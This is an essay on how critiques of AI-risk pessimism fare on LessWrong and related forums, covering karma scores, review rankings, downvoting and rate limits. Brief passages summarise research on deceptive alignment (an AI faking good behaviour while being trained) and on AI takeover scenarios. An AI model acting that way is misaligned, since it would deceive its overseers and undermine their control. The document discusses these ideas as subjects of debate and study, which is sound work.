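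In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people post research on web forums without peer review. Others build on it very quickly because they all think the problem is urgent. Many of them had also read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. If 20 posts start from an idea in one of those books, a reader may mistake their agreement for 20 independent judgements. A critic who rejects the idea then seems to be arguing against all 20 authors.

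Ahmed also told Justin Hendrix in an interview (Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that she had met people wearing effective altruist slogans or logos who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community. She noticed that some computer science professors took grants for time away from teaching and didn't ask much about the donors' beliefs. Evidently people can belong to these circles, or be paid by them, without accepting all their beliefs.

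Ahmed told Hendrix that the community was already tight-knit before Bankman-Fried's money arrived. The Alignment Forum's reliance on personal trust fits that description, but it doesn't show that its members all agree. Ahmed and colleagues studied a much larger community, of which the forum is a small part, and they didn't compare how similar work by sceptics and pessimists is treated.

Their own paper also came from a circle of like-minded people. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue in which it appeared, told Hendrix that they had looked for papers about power in AI that other outlets had found too negative. The contributors reviewed each other's work in a process Metcalf called "supportive". The editors set it up this way because they thought ordinary reviewers discouraged criticism of the AI field, much as the Alignment Forum's founders thought an open forum would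 drive away good researchers. Both groups may have been right about the problem, but their solutions make it less likely that a hostile reader will see a paper before publication.

When a user later posted a link to the paper on LessWrong, with its abstract and introduction, the post drew three comments. The first complained that the text was hard to read and its main point difficult to find. In the second, the user explained that they hadn't written the paper, and the third was about formatting. None of the comments attacked the paper or discussed its claims.

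*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), which reports on conversations with 17 AI safety experts, gives some reason to doubt that people in the field all think alike. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them opposed the standard views than the interviewers had expected. The sample was small, and everyone in it had chosen to work on AI safety. An expert who fears misuse of AI by criminals or governments more than AI seizing power would count as a dissenter in such a group, but could easily agree with the Alignment Forum's founders that there is a catastrophe to avert.

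## Which critiques of AI pessimism have been rated highly?

In 2023 a LessWrong user compared arguing against AI doom on the site to telling the leaders of a Mormon congregation that Joseph Smith was a fraud. Another user replied that Paul Christiano's list of reasons for thinking Yudkowsky wrong had for a while been the post with the most karma. Readers who suppress dissent wouldn't have voted for that post, but how much such counterexamples show depends on how much of the pessimists' case the successful critics accepted and how other people's critiques were rated.

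### Four successes

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the earliest well-known example in May 2012. After repeated requests for GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell wouldn't recommend it to donors. He complained that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both would calculate which action best achieves some aim, given the data they have. An agent would then carry out the action, while a tool would only show people the answer and the reasoning, as Google Maps shows a route. Karnofsky thought tools would be much safer, and that advanced AI would probably work that way by default.

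Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the institute about its own plan. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if it built an immensely powerful AI with goals it believed to be safe, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. He also called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. His post attacks one pessimistic organisation, including its competence, more than it attacks the idea that AI could be catastrophic.

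In December 2025, LessWrong's page of posts about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showed Karnofsky's critique with 332 points and 1,277 comments. No other post from 2012 on that page had more than 87 points, and the institute's official reply had 71. Many commenters on Karnofsky's post rejected the tool argument. Yudkowsky answered that the mathematics of a safe tool isn't much easier than that of a safe agent. A system administrator said he routinely saves himself work by letting programs that answer questions act on their answers. Readers apparently gave a lot of points to an argument that many of them disputed, although one commenter thought the post mostly summed up what regulars already believed.

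*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) came out in June 2022, two weeks after the post it responds to, Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". In April 2025 LessWrong listed it with 898 points and 223 comments, second among all posts of 2022 behind Yudkowsky's, which had 929 points. Christiano first accepts that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that dangerous systems could plausibly exist soon. His disagreements include how suddenly AI will improve and how much interpretability research can help. One commenter felt better on hearing Christiano put the risk at 20%, having expected a figure between 30% and 90%.

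Christiano therefore agrees that AI is dangerous but disagrees about how dangerous it is. In the Mormon comparison, he is closer to a bishop arguing with another bishop about doctrine than to a visiting atheist.

Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" appeared in October 2022 ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace divided the usual argument into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad, and the future will then probably be bad. She listed gaps in each step. For example, an AI whose values differ slightly from ours might still produce a world we would like. The post had 369 points and 124 comments in December 2025.

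Quintin Pope's "My Objections to 'We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky'", from March 2023, answers a podcast interview point by point. Pope argues that human evolution is a poor guide to how AI training works, and that training shapes an AI's values more reliably than Yudkowsky thinks. The post had 364 points and 233 comments on LessWrong in June 2026, making it the 19th-highest-scoring post of 2023. Yudkowsky's own appeal from the same month, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", had 294 points. Of the four, Pope's post is the best evidence against suppression of dissent, because he rejects much of the case for doom itself.

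### The verdict of the Annual Review

The Annual Review began with posts from 2018, so Karnofsky's earlier post was not eligible. According to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, Christiano's post came third and Grace's 18th among the 5,330 posts of that year. "AGI Ruin" and another very pessimistic post by Yudkowsky took the first two places. The site permanently displays the top 50 posts, including Christiano's and Grace's, as what it calls its best work.

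A useful comparison for Grace's post is Ajeya Cotra's pessimistic "Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover", which came out three months earlier. In April 2025 Cotra's post had 368 points and Grace's had 371. If readers were marking Grace's post down heavily for its conclusion, it would have to be much better than Cotra's to score about the same. Cotra's post did somewhat better in the Review, where it came tenth.

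Grace's critique was rated lower than another of her 2022 posts, "Let's think about slowing down AI", which had 551 points and came fourth in the Review. But the two posts have different subjects, and in 2022 the proposal to slow down was itself unorthodox among people who worried about AI.

Pope did much less well. "My Objections" came 87th in LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, and LessWrong displays only the top 50 posts from that year. Yudkowsky's appeal to shut AI down came sixth, though it was about 24 places below Pope's post by karma. The small, committed group that votes in the Review may have judged these posts by their stance, but other kinds of post also ranked much lower in the Review than by karma. "The Waluigi Effect", a speculative theory of why chatbots misbehave, had the second-highest karma of 2023 and doesn't appear in the ranking. Matthew Barnett came 63rd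 with a post questioning whether the pessimists' older arguments about human values still hold, now that language models understand those values fairly well.

The site's lists of top posts don't mark which ones the moderators curated, so they give no direct evidence of how moderators treated these four.

### Similar views, lower scores

LessWrong's page of sceptical posts also includes critiques that had much lower scores on 13 December 2025. Jacob Cannell's "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom", from April 2023, had 109 points and 111 comments that day. Cannell argued that the human brain already computes about as efficiently as physics allows, which leaves AI less room to advance rapidly beyond it, and that AI trained on human culture will think in fairly human ways.

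DavidW's February 2023 post on deceptive alignment had 89 points and 29 comments. An AI can fake good behaviour only once it understands that people are training it and has long-term goals of its own to protect. DavidW thinks it will probably have learned to pursue its trainers' goals before then, and so will have no reason to deceive them.

"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", by Nora Belrose and Pope, received 99 points and 178 comments after it was posted in February 2024. It disputes the argument that training will probably produce an AI that fakes good behaviour, because far more possible goals would lead an AI to fake it than to behave well sincerely. Belrose and Pope replied that there are also far more ways for a neural network to memorise its training examples and fail on new ones than to learn the general pattern. The same reasoning therefore predicts that networks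 will memorise, but in practice they usually learn the pattern.

Alex Turner's "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" followed a week later and had 160 points and 86 comments. Neither post came near the 50 highest-scoring posts of 2024. The 50th had 267 points on Lightcone Infrastructure's list in June 2026.

Only three of those 50 posts had more comments than Belrose and Pope's. Given that much argument, its 99 points probably reflect disagreement among voters more than lack of interest. Posts have no separate vote for agreement.

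### Replies to *AI 2027* and to Yudkowsky's book

In June 2025, titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which objected that the *AI 2027* team had presented a short story as a forecast based on rigorous modelling. titotal examined the models in detail, found them badly flawed, and offered six different stories that fit the data. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, has a page of the same name that gives the post 369 karma and 40 comments but no date for the figures. The critique also appeared on LessWrong's podcast for curated and popular posts, though it could have qualified by popularity alone.

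Users of Lightcone's forum gave a high score to an attack on a project that Lightcone had helped to promote. But the attack was easy for pessimists to accept, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone in 2040 could agree with all of it.

Reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, covered a wider range. *IABIED*, LessWrong's collection of posts about the book, lists their scores as of June 2026. Buck Shlegeris's review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), had 207 points. It praised the writing but set out one "big disagreement" about the gap between the book's title and the more careful claim in its text, which covers only AI built with techniques like today's. The computer scientist Boaz Barak had 125 points for "A non-review", and Darren McKee had 65 for a review that called the book "an unfortunate miss". The user joshc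 had 29 for "If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine", which directly contradicted the book's title.

*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, called the book "significantly less coherent" than its authors' earlier writing. A link to the review posted by Vaniver, the Lightcone board member, got 54 points and 5 comments, while a rebuttal by Max Harms, who works at MIRI, got 227 points and 51 comments.

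But Harms wrote a 20-minute post for LessWrong, while Vaniver only linked to Collier's article. Zvi Mowshowitz, a well-known blogger who largely shares the book's alarm, also linked to his own articles about it in three LessWrong posts, which had 61, 59 and 33 points. The link to Collier's hostile review therefore did about as well as links to a sympathetic writer's articles, and the difference in format may explain most of the gap between Collier's score and Harms's.

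### What the high scorers have in common

The table gives the critiques in order of score. The Review of 2025 posts has no result yet.

| Critique | Points | Comments | Date of score | Reading time | Annual Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, June 2022 | 898 | 223 | April 2025 | 18 min | 3rd |
| Grace, October 2022 | 369 | 124 | December 2025 | 34 min | 18th |
| titotal, June 2025 | 369 | 40 | Undated | Over an hour as audio | No result yet |
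| Pope, March 2023 | 364 | 233 | June 2026 | 39 min | 87th |
| Karnofsky, May 2012 | 332 | 1,277 | December 2025 | 29 min | Too early |
| Shlegeris, September 2025 | 207 | 46 | June 2026 | 8 min | No result yet |
| Turner, March 2024 | 160 | 86 | December 2025 | 12 min | Not established |
| Barak, September 2025 | 125 | 50 | June 2026 | 4 min | No result yet |
| Cannell, April 2023 | 109 | 111 | December 2025 | 9 min | Not ranked |
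| Belrose and Pope, February 2024 | 99 | 178 | December 2025 | 14 min | Not established |
| DavidW, February 2023 | 89 | 29 | December 2025 | 14 min | Not ranked |
| joshc, September 2025 | 29 | 24 | June 2026 | 7 min | No result yet |

The five critiques with more than 300 points each take at least 18 minutes to read, while the seven with fewer take at most 14. Long posts have room to answer objections, and readers may also reward visible effort. But a long post can still score low. "Two Tales of AI Takeover: My Doubts", by a user called Violet Hour, takes 29 minutes to read and had 29 points in December 2025. Short posts can also score high, and Barnett's two-minute note about an error in one of Yudkowsky's books had 377 points in June 2026.

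Several of the successful critics also consulted the people they were criticising. Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post. titotal thanked Eli Lifland, who had worked on the *AI 2027* models, for checking the critique for errors. Shlegeris thanked Habryka and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, for their comments. Consulting the other side catches mistakes before hostile readers do, but it depends on their willingness to answer, which a stranger can't count on.

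Politeness seems to help, but blunter critiques can also be rated highly. Commenters praised Karnofsky for being non-confrontational, and one said he had obviously thought hard about how his audience would react. In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thanked titotal for the substance of his critique but complained about the word "bad" in its title. Readers evidently upvoted the critique anyway.

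Readers may tolerate a harsher tone from pessimists than from sceptics. *Linkpost Christiano on agreement disagreement with Yudkowsky*, a post on the EA Forum, said that Christiano's reply lacks the "rhetorical oomph" of "AGI Ruin". A LessWrong commenter called Yudkowsky's recent posts actively insulting to the reader. "AGI Ruin" still scored higher than Christiano's reply. Yudkowsky's fame could explain this as well as his opinions do, and there is no equally famous sceptic who has been as rude to compare him with.

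Reputation explains some of the other scores. Shlegeris wrote the post that came first in the 2023 Review, and Christiano had long been one of the field's leading researchers. Others also shared Christiano's opinions. A reviewer in the 2022 Review put him and most people on companies' safety teams in one camp and MIRI in another. One commenter had privately listed their disagreements with "AGI Ruin" and was happy to find that much of the list matched Christiano's. Another complained that Yudkowsky's writing made almost everyone except "recurring characters like Paul Christiano" feel that they should keep quiet. If both comments are typical, some of Christiano's 898 points came from people who had been waiting for someone like him to object.

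titotal had no such position to start from, and his two sceptical posts of May 2023 got modest scores. A month after them he published an experiment with chess, about when a stronger player can overcome a shortage of pieces, and it reached 325. By 2025 he could get 369 for a long technical attack. Pope's record is less tidy. His first post against the comparison with evolution, in August 2022, had 78 points. He returned to the subject three weeks after "My Objections" and got 201, but the post with Belrose a year later got 99. A critic's reputation can grow on LessWrong without any change of opinion, and it doesn't guarantee the next score.

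Critics probably also score lower when they reject more of the forums' shared premises. Christiano, Shlegeris and titotal ask worried readers to be less certain or to change a predicted date. DavidW, Cannell and joshc ask them to conclude that the central fear is mostly mistaken, and their posts scored between 29 and 109. Pope asks nearly as much and scored 364, so readers don't apply a fixed penalty for greater disagreement. The size of any penalty can't be estimated from a dozen posts that also differ in length, fame and year.

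### What a few famous posts can prove

The high scores refute the claim that LessWrong forbids dissent or automatically votes it down. They fit poorly with some milder claims but are fully consistent with others. For example, if readers gave every sceptical post half the points they would give an equally good pessimistic one, a sceptical post that would otherwise get 740 points would still get 370, about as many as Grace's has, and people could still cite it as proof of fairness. A post that would otherwise get 50 points would get 25 and miss the podcast for posts with at least 30.

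The most successful sceptical posts are also a poor guide to how well such posts usually score. Of the 27 posts on LessWrong's page of sceptical arguments, 14 had 39 points or fewer in December 2025, while Grace and Pope's two best-known posts had more than a third of all the points.

The figure of 39 points may understate how well sceptical essays do. DavidW, who last edited the page's description, wrote five of the 27, and three of those are just links to texts elsewhere. More importantly, most pessimistic posts don't score as highly as "AGI Ruin" either. Unknown authors often get no response, whatever they argue. A 19-minute critique of MIRI's reasoning by Max Abecassis, from September 2025, had one point and no comments three months later. A post on the same page inviting people to work on emotionally intelligent AI also had one point and no comments.

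### The objection of 2012

One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued at the time that its success proved little. The commenter said nobody could question Karnofsky's knowledge or reputation, so Yudkowsky would have proved the critics right if he had received the post badly. According to the commenter, earlier critics without that standing had made similar points, but their posts had stayed in Discussion, the less prestigious of the site's two sections, and people had almost ignored them.

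The first part of the objection is sound. Suppose someone thinks the forum is equally likely to be biased or fair. A fair forum would welcome a critic like Karnofsky 90% of the time, and a biased one would do so 80% of the time, to avoid embarrassment. Seeing the welcome should lower that person's estimate of bias only from 50% to 47%. If the critic were instead unknown, with an equally good post, a fair forum might welcome them 50% of the time and a biased one 10% of the time. Seeing that welcome should lower the estimate from 50% to 17%, so the reception of obscure critics is much better evidence than the reception of famous ones.

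The second part, about the neglect of earlier critics, is a claim that the old scores can partly test. LessWrong's page about the institute lists four critical posts from 2010:

- "Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", a link to an AI researcher's article, had 42 points and 414 comments.
- "Existential Risk and Public Relations" had 41 points and 629 comments.
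- "What I would like the SIAI to publish" had 36 points and 225 comments.
- "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?" had 22 points and 633 comments.

These scores are far below Karnofsky's 332, but scores were generally low in 2010. On the same page, a fundraising challenge for the institute and an invitation to become a visiting fellow there had 38 points each, and a set of video answers from Yudkowsky had 49. The critics scored about as well as the institute's supporters and drew far more comments. Goertzel, the only critic with a professional reputation in AI, scored one point more than a pseudonymous user.

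So readers hadn't ignored at least these four earlier critics, though the criticism may not have reached everyone. One regular who mostly read about psychology said Karnofsky's objections were new to them, and that they had often heard people on LessWrong recommend giving to the institute.

The discussion below the objection soon turned to voting. The objector had confused the replies to a whole post with the replies to one comment, lost points after another user pointed this out, and complained that nobody would have been so strict with an ally. A third user examined the exchange and largely agreed, saying that readers treated good arguments fairly but voted down weak dissent while voting up equally weak support. Eleven years later, Raemon described much the same voting pattern. Famous critiques can't be used to test for it, because nobody thinks they are weak.

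A critic's standing may have mattered most for getting an answer. Karnofsky wrote that the institute's supporters had previously dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings, and that the institute had published nothing that clearly addressed them. After he published his post, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both wrote long responses. Muehlhauser conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered, and said he was working on both problems. But the institute was already changing. Muehlhauser had become director only the previous autumn, and in January 2012, four months before Karnofsky's post, he had published a post called "The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem", which had 84 points and 307 comments.

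## Which critical posts were voted down, and what do their authors say?

In August 2023 the blogger omnizoid posted an essay on LessWrong called *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. Readers voted it well below zero, and omnizoid was then rate-limited and complained. This is the best-documented case of readers voting down a critic, because many users and some moderators publicly explained what they thought had gone wrong.

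### omnizoid's attack on Yudkowsky

omnizoid had once been a great fan of Yudkowsky, but came to think him confidently wrong about nearly every subject that omnizoid knew anything about. The essay argues this mainly from three examples in philosophy.

One concerns philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that match people atom for atom but have no conscious experience. Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something more than physics. omnizoid complained that Yudkowsky had refuted only the version of this view in which consciousness has no effects, and had treated it as the whole view. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the zombie argument, had made the same objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post.

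omnizoid also attacked functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares. It tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who uses the same decision procedure. The last example was Yudkowsky's opinion that pigs and almost all other animals are almost certainly not conscious, which omnizoid compared with the evidence from neuroscience that all mammals are.

None of these examples is about AI. omnizoid calls AI "a genuine risk" and thinks Yudkowsky has probably done more good than harm by warning about it. He mostly cited other critics, such as Jacob Cannell, on Yudkowsky's AI forecasts because he didn't feel qualified to judge them. The case therefore shows how LessWrong's readers treated an attack on the site's founder, but it is only indirect evidence of how they treat sceptics of AI risk.

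The essay opened with a quotation from the linguist Paul Postal accusing Noam Chomsky of saying nothing true. The quotation originally included a line about lying for fun, although omnizoid added that he didn't think Yudkowsky was knowingly dishonest. He later cut the line about lying, called the tone "not ideal" and said he was changing much of it. Editing a post doesn't reset its score, so votes against the harsher version still counted unless the voters changed them.

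One commenter saw the post at −9 after 63 votes, and another saw it at −24 after 75. If nobody changed a vote in between, the last 12 votes lowered the score by 15 points, so some of them must have been worth more than one point. Readers were more divided than one might guess from the negative score. About a third of the 75 votes would have been upvotes if every vote had been worth one point, and 42% if votes had been worth two points on average. The commenter who reported the −24 guessed 40–44%, and thought that someone who writes such a post should be able to keep posting and replying.

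omnizoid found that he couldn't reply freely even under his own posts. Raemon then removed that restriction for everyone. omnizoid accepted that LessWrong users found many of his views dumb, but objected that the site's design made them hard to communicate.

### Loyalty or bad arguments?

In the discussion of his complaint, one user thought it obvious that readers had downvoted the essay for bashing Yudkowsky. Another called the heavy downvoting tribal, saying that people had assumed the opposing view was crazy and hadn't tried to understand it. But this user thought omnizoid's posts had the same fault.

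John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed, saying that omnizoid was repeating arguments that "most long-time LWers have long since dismissed as dumb". He compared the essay to one claiming that a famous philosophical thought experiment proves AI can never be an existential risk. He was fairly sure that readers would still have downvoted omnizoid's posts heavily if they could have recorded disagreement separately, but this can't be checked because posts have no agreement vote.

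Raemon thought omnizoid had argued badly about a familiar topic "in a fairly inflammatory way" and deserved the limit. But he also said that people get more downvotes on subjects that involve group loyalties, and wished they didn't. He had tried to design the limits to restrict people who argued badly but not those downvoted mainly because of such loyalties. He wasn't sure he had succeeded, though he mostly agreed with the limits the software had imposed over the previous month.

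A user said it was suspiciously convenient that people who like a downvoted post tend to say voters punished it for being controversial, while people who dislike it say voters punished it for being bad. The user suggested staying neutral, but someone replied that readers can do better by looking at the arguments.

The most useful judges of omnizoid's essay are people who disliked it but had no wish to protect Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had replied to it partly by citing a "basic rule of epistemic conduct" that critics should show someone's claims are wrong before attacking the person. Zack M. Davis, who would later attack the ban on Said Achmiz, argued in *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism* (2023) that no such rule exists. But Davis also called the essay bad and said omnizoid had not understood what problems Yudkowsky's decision theory was meant to solve. Another commenter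 who rejected the rule said hardly anyone disputed that the essay was bad.

Omnizoid also posted the essay on the EA Forum. A commenter there with a PhD in the philosophy of consciousness wasn't a fan of Yudkowsky and thought him far too confident on every topic in the essay. But some of omnizoid's philosophy also seemed not quite right to the commenter, who said that denying animal consciousness was extremely rare among experts but perhaps not unheard of.

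Davis's post is also evidence that LessWrong's readers will upvote criticism of Yudkowsky. It had 60 points in a list of links, from June 2025 or later, that appears under omnizoid's essay. In the same list, a reply defending Yudkowsky's rule had 37, and a December 2024 post about the "low information density" of Yudkowsky and LessWrong had 14. The comparison with omnizoid's −24 isn't exact, because Davis was an established author and his target was narrower, but these scores would be hard to explain if readers automatically voted down attacks on the founder.

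Loyalty may still have lowered the score. One user guessed that a similar essay about how often Jesus was wrong would have scored between zero and a dozen points, because most readers would have ignored it. If so, the choice of target lowered omnizoid's score by 24 to 36 points. The user thought this might be how voting should work, since a post that attracts many readers and disappoints them wastes more time than one that nobody opens.

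Stance bias also led some voters to favour the critic. One commenter found most of the essay's examples unpersuasive but upvoted it because they thought people needed to see Yudkowsky as more fallible.

The essay's weak arguments and insulting tone are probably enough to explain its negative score, though the choice of Yudkowsky as a target probably explains some of how low the score was. The essay's faults were avoidable. One user advised omnizoid to write separately about each of the three topics first. The user argued that if readers agreed with those posts, omnizoid could cite them as evidence that Yudkowsky is often wrong, and if readers didn't, a general attack had no chance of persuading them.

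### Nora Belrose's comments

In *What's with all the bans recently* (2024), Gerald Monroe called Nora Belrose one of the site's best contributors on how AI systems work, linked to her comments and told readers to look at the "wall of downvotes". He contrasted her with Max H, who is very worried about AI and, in Monroe's opinion, sometimes contradicts mainstream science. But Monroe conceded that Max H wrote better than all the restricted users on his list.

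Monroe didn't say how many of Belrose's comments were downvoted, quote their scores, or specify whether he meant karma or agreement votes. If most of the downvotes were agreement votes, they would show only that Belrose's opinions were unpopular, which is not in dispute.

Belrose's EA Forum profile, which gives her job as head of interpretability at the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, lists 27 comments and 297 karma. That is a good total for a critic of AI pessimism, but it neither confirms nor refutes what Monroe said about LessWrong, because it comes from another site and includes karma from posts. For example, one post with 351 points and 27 comments averaging −2 would produce the same total.

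Her comments on the EA Forum are often blunt. She asked one opponent to stop calling the space of possible minds enormous, because nobody had explained how to measure it. When a reader said that "no evidence" in the title of her post with Pope overstated its conclusion, she called this an isolated demand for rigor. She also gave specific reasons for her views, arguing for example that people have far more control over AI systems than over other people. Readers who voted such comments down may have objected to the tone, the argument or the conclusion, and the score alone doesn't show which.

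Monroe may be right about the scores, but there is evidence that people at the two sites took her seriously. Several of her comments have appeared on the Alignment Forum, including in a long technical exchange in which she and defenders of the counting argument challenged each other's mathematics. On LessWrong, a commenter thanked her and Pope for their detailed models and thoughtful objections.

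### Which opinions do people expect to be voted down?

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, asked LessWrong users to name a belief they held that they expected would get negative karma if they stated it sincerely in an ordinary conversation on the site. Other users could then vote on whether that prediction was right.

In at least three of the answers, users questioned common views about AI risk. One user thought the community underestimated the danger of nuclear war and overestimated the danger of extinction from AI. Another thought that work on preventing extinction was overfunded compared with work on improving the future in other ways. A third said that even if counting arguments for misaligned AI were right, they wouldn't show that the problem is as hard as MIRI thinks.

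In many other answers, users expected downvotes for views unrelated to scepticism about AI, such as that God is real, that Buddhism had damaged the community's thinking, or that the community should exclude racists and fascists. One user who largely accepted the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* said that Yudkowsky was deeply irrational in some ways.

These answers show what people expect, and the expectations may be wrong. For example, Belrose and Pope's post had 99 points, and the belief about counting arguments is milder than its title. Two people admitted that they had deliberately written more inflammatory versions of what they would normally post. They may have thought that softer versions would not be voted down, and that readers punish the wording more than the opinion. Another user doubted that many opinions would get negative karma on their own, and thought readers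 mostly vote down replies that seem unreasonable in context. This could be a problem for critics, whose comments are usually replies.

A user called J took a more cynical view in *J's Shortform*, writing that people who ask for unpopular opinions really want false examples, to which readers can give karma while voting to disagree. J thought this let the community feel that it encourages dissent. J also wrote that downvotes had made it impossible to reply to one critic, and that the site was deliberately designed to let high-karma users shape it.

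J's theory is difficult to test because downvotes can be taken as evidence that the site suppresses dissent, and upvotes as evidence that the dissent was only a token. *The Perils of Popularity*, which argues that upvotes turn LessWrong into a popularity contest, has a similar problem. One reader joked in the comments that the post would be more successful the further its score fell below zero. The post gives no example of good writing that readers voted down. Two commenters still thought it was partly right. One suggested separate agreement votes for posts, and the other noted that courts don't trust even trained judges to be neutral in every case, while LessWrong users vote within minutes and often when they are tired.

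Yarrow Bouchard made a more precise prediction, about the EA Forum, which uses LessWrong's voting code. Bouchard doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, will arrive soon. Bouchard suggested that a user whose posts did well imagine opening a pseudonymous account and arguing that near-term AGI is very unlikely. Bouchard was sure that the new account would earn much less karma per post or comment, even with the same effort and care.

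This would be a better test than most complaints offer, because the writer's ability would be the same and nobody would recognise the name. But the user mostly avoided controversial subjects, so a lower score might only show that controversy attracts downvotes. A fairer comparison would be with another new account that argued equally well that AGI is coming soon.

Bouchard also gave examples of comments that readers had downvoted. Some used standard definitions from machine learning, and one pointed out an error that the Forecasting Research Institute later acknowledged and corrected. If Bouchard's account is right, voters made clear mistakes in those cases. But one item in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, from 18 April 2025, had 41 points on an undated copy of the forum. And about five people had argued with Bouchard at length over two months, of whom three changed their minds to some extent. Bouchard's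 arguments apparently did better with people who discussed them than with people who only voted.

The other user thought LessWrong might be fairer, because unpopular opinions there often got many upvotes along with many disagreement votes. They also suggested that some readers downvote people who sound like members of a hostile group, and that the least thoughtful quarter of voters are especially likely to do this. Bouchard replied that dividing people into friends and outsiders makes a community overconfident in its mistakes.

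### Do unpopular views need better arguments?

Critics and defenders of the voting system agree that dissenting views are held to a higher standard. In the discussion of omnizoid's complaint, the longtime user shminux said that people can express even silly views on LessWrong without being downvoted if they treat their opponents with respect. But the further a view is from the local mainstream, shminux wrote, "the better, tighter and clearer your argument must be". Someone close to the mainstream can cut corners, though shminux advised against it. Even shminux hadn't always managed to follow this advice. The software had sometimes limited shminux's account after downvotes, and the account was on Monroe's list in 2024.

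The burden on critics covers tone as well as argument. Bouchard complained that when most of a group disagrees with you, "you have to be nicer to people than they are to you". One commenter who disliked the snark in omnizoid's essay admitted that Yudkowsky is sometimes snarky too, but said they had never seen him be snarky to the same extent.

Critics may also be expected to do a lot of reading. When readers voted down a newcomer's criticism of Yudkowsky's ideas, a friendly user explained that the front page has limited space and that popular posts had already dealt with parts of the argument. The user recommended the Sequences, hundreds of early essays that Yudkowsky wrote for the site, and said that anyone who finished them would deserve to post criticism again. A newcomer who praised the essays in an equally muddled post might not have been told to read them all first.

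The usual defence is that every field works this way. Scientists who challenge an accepted theory have to show that they understand it, and an engineer who claims to have built a perpetual motion machine needs much better evidence than one who claims to have built a pump. This reasoning is sound. Suppose a reader thinks a popular view is 90% likely to be true and an unpopular one 10% likely. Suppose also that people can find an argument of a certain strength for 60% of true views and 20% of false ones. After seeing one such argument for each view, the reader should think the popular view is 96% likely and the unpopular one 25% likely. The unpopular view would need a second, independent argument of the same strength to reach 50%.

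This is a good reason for the reader to keep doubting the unpopular view, but not to give the argument for it less karma. That argument raised the reader's estimate by 15 percentage points, compared with only 6 for the argument for the popular view. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, and someone who wants to learn should want more arguments like the one they learned more from. Scoring it lower than an equally good argument for the popular view is stance bias, even if the reader's opinion is reasonable.

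Wentworth's objection about old arguments is stronger. Readers who have already considered an argument learn nothing from seeing it again, but this is also true of old arguments for AI doom. If readers vote down repetition of both kinds, they are filtering for novelty, but if they vote down only the sceptical arguments and upvote the pessimistic ones, they are applying the double standard that Raemon described.

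The comparison with science also depends on how the field reached its consensus. No experiment has yet settled whether a superhuman AI would seize power, whereas anyone can test a pump. A user in the discussion of omnizoid's complaint imagined a website for Donald Trump's supporters whose members voted down every Biden supporter and called them fools who had wandered into a garden. Its moderators could say, as LessWrong's defenders do, that outsiders need to argue better. That defence depends on the strength of the evidence behind the local consensus, which a critic may be disputing.

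Specialists elsewhere may also disagree with LessWrong. In a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. One commenter thought omnizoid would be in poor company if he saw any merit in taking both boxes. The reply was that about three-quarters of decision theorists would take both. So omnizoid needed an unusually good argument on LessWrong for a view that, by that figure, most specialists hold.

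The double burden on critics is partly ordinary caution and partly bias against their position. Readers can reasonably expect critics to know the main replies to their argument. The burden becomes unfair when readers punish opponents for rudeness, gaps and repetition that they forgive in allies.

### People who stop posting

Some users said they had given up. One wrote in the discussion of Monroe's post that they had stopped taking part because of a rate limit. They thought their comments showed neither bad faith nor ignorance, and wrote, "I just don't fully agree". They added that better conversations were happening elsewhere. But they also compared Yudkowsky to L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, so readers may have voted them down for reasons besides disagreement.

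Another user admitted to writing long, ranting comments that were hard to understand, but believed about one reader in ten would find something valuable in them. The user was frustrated to get −15 karma and no replies, since a critic needs to find only one mistake. "Self-censorship doesn't suit me," the user wrote, and said they would leave if the site required it. They were still taking part in the discussion when they were surprised to discover a new rate limit.

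Limits may also drive people away unintentionally. Monroe noticed that many restricted users never wrote the 20 further comments needed to push an unpopular one out of the calculation, so a limit that should have lasted a few weeks became permanent in practice. Limits can also keep people out of debates about the limits themselves. Under one post about the rules, a user said they would have commented earlier but had been under a limit each time they thought of it.

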